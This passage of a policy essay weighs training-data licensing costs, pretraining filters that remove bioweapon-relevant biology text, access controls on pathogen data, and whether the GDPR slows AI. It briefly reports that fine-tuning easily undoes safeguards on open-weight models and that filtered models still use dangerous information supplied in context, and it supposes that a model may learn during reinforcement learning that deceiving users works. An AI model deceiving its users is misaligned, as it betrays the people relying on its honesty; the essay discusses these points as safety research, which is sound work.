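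A leading developer can afford $1.5 billion. AI companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute, and one that spent $30 billion a year would spend $1.5 billion in 18 days. In the largest smuggling case that Epoch AI examined, servers worth $2.5 billion contained the equivalent of about 141,000 H100s. At that price, $1.5 billion would buy the equivalent of about 85,000 H100s, roughly an eighth of what xAI had at the end of 2025. A university or start-up could not pay nearly that much.

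The settlement is also a poor guide to the price of a licence, because it compensates authors for piracy, not training. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that had bought the books could have trained on them without paying the authors anything more. If second-hand copies cost $20 each, buying all 482,460 books would cost less than $10 million, plus scanning.

If courts or legislators required licences, the effect would depend on the price and on how much text needed one. A book of 100,000 words is about 133,000 tokens, so $3,000 per book is 2.25 cents per token. At that price, 41 trillion tokens would cost over $900 billion, which no developer could afford. If a developer paid $1.5 billion for the same amount of text, the owners would get about five cents per thousand words. Licensing could therefore make large-scale pretraining impossible or add only a minor expense. Finding and paying the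 owners of billions of web pages might be harder than affording the fee.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

The licences and opt-outs discussed so far apply to harmless and dangerous text alike. Developers can instead remove text on a particular dangerous subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on text about biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They focused mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Users can easily undo most of the safeguards that developers add to such models after pretraining.

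The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model's data was unfiltered. For the others, a program flagged every document with two or more matches to a list of biological terms. The stricter version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a gentler version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and restored some of them, so the filter removed only 4.96% of that stage's documents. The filtering took less than 1% as much compute as the training.

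O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose questions are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. Choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on that version, but no worse than the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

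The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them, or training the finished models further on a smaller dataset. Filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, while a few hundred steps were enough to undo earlier safeguards. Circuit breaking, an earlier method that disrupts a trained model's processing of dangerous material, stopped working even after fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles. Filtering still worked after the same fine-tuning.

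Filtering does not help if someone gives the model the missing information. When the researchers included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it, and a model with a search tool might do the same with what it finds. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences resisted every attack. The models were small and weaker than other open models of their size, and the test measures knowledge of facts, not the ability to make a weapon. The results are good evidence that filtering can keep a model ignorant of a subject, but they do not show how much filtering would reduce the risk from a frontier model.

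O'Brien and colleagues removed about as large a share of their data as Fan and colleagues did by excluding opted-out sites, and neither removal hurt general performance much. But only O'Brien and colleagues' filtering was designed to make a model safer, and it measurably changed what the model knew. Their experiment also relied on an open collection of web text that a broad licensing rule might have made unavailable.

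Filtering is less likely to prevent loss of control. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and sometimes found that the resulting models were easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. A model may also discover during RL that deceiving its users works, whatever its developer removed from the pretraining data.

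### Controlling data before anyone publishes it

Filtering is also voluntary, and other people can still train on whatever one developer leaves out. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) therefore propose controls on some new biological data before it becomes generally available. They divide data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The higher levels cover increasingly sensitive information about viruses, and the top one is for data that could help AI learn how a virus capable of causing a pandemic might become more dangerous.

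Researchers would work with the most sensitive data in a trusted research environment. Approved users send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY uses this method for health records in England. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that such systems have not yet handled large AI training runs, which might need special computing clusters.

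Some evidence suggests that withholding such data works. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out certain data on viruses, and both models performed worse on tasks involving viruses. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that testers could still get ESM3 to reproduce some of what its developers had excluded. The review recommends leaving out sensitive data as one of several protections. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their levels would need revision if models could learn dangerous skills from ordinary biological data.

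More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls of this kind, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, recommends that governments regularly review the restrictions and keep access open in almost every other field. A memo published by EBRC (2026), an American engineering biology consortium, proposes similar controls for the US government's own biological data. It warns that records that are harmless on their own can identify patients or reveal dangerous details when combined.

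Such controls could slow medical research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how they would have worked at the start of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, but officials would have to recognise the outbreak first. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, when there were only a few dozen confirmed cases. A delay of even two weeks then could have held up tests and vaccines, so the exception would have to take effect very quickly.

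New data of this kind is much easier to control than web text. A limited number of laboratories produce it, many depend on public funding that could come with conditions, and nobody has put copies on the internet yet. Most AI developers don't need this data, so controlling it would barely slow AI in general. The controls would reduce the risk that someone uses AI to make a biological weapon, but they wouldn't give anyone more time to solve alignment.

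### Does privacy law need a safety benefit?

Some supporters of privacy law may want to count AI safety among its benefits. If the GDPR delayed a dangerous model by a month, and researchers used that month well, people would be safer even if legislators had not intended this.

However, the effect on the frontier is probably much smaller. The earlier calculation from the patent studies implied that the GDPR reduced useful AI work worldwide by between 0.2% and 2%. If capability normally doubles every four months and progress is proportional to useful work, each doubling would take between six hours and two and a half days longer. This crude estimate is based on old data and leaves out any direct effect of losing training text. It also leaves out side effects, which should be counted along with the delay because some could make AI less safe.

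Protecting privacy and slowing AI are also different goals. Suppose a developer replaced every name and identifying detail in its training data with invented ones. This would protect the woman on the patients' forum in Lyon and her doctor, but the model would probably be almost as capable as before, so the law would protect privacy without slowing AI much.

Privacy regulators are in no position to pursue slower AI as well as privacy. The GDPR does not make them responsible for how fast AI advances, and a regulator that blocked a lawful use of data in order to slow AI would be exceeding its powers. Presenting privacy law as a way to slow AI could also weaken political support for the law, because governments that want to lead in AI would have another reason to loosen it.

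Privacy law can be justified without any effect on the pace of AI. The doctor in Lyon has an interest in whether a chatbot repeats a patient's accusation, and that interest is the same whether superintelligence is two years away or fifty. Legislators can weigh that interest against the burden on European firms and researchers. A few days' delay at the frontier is a weak reason to accept a burden that would otherwise be too great.
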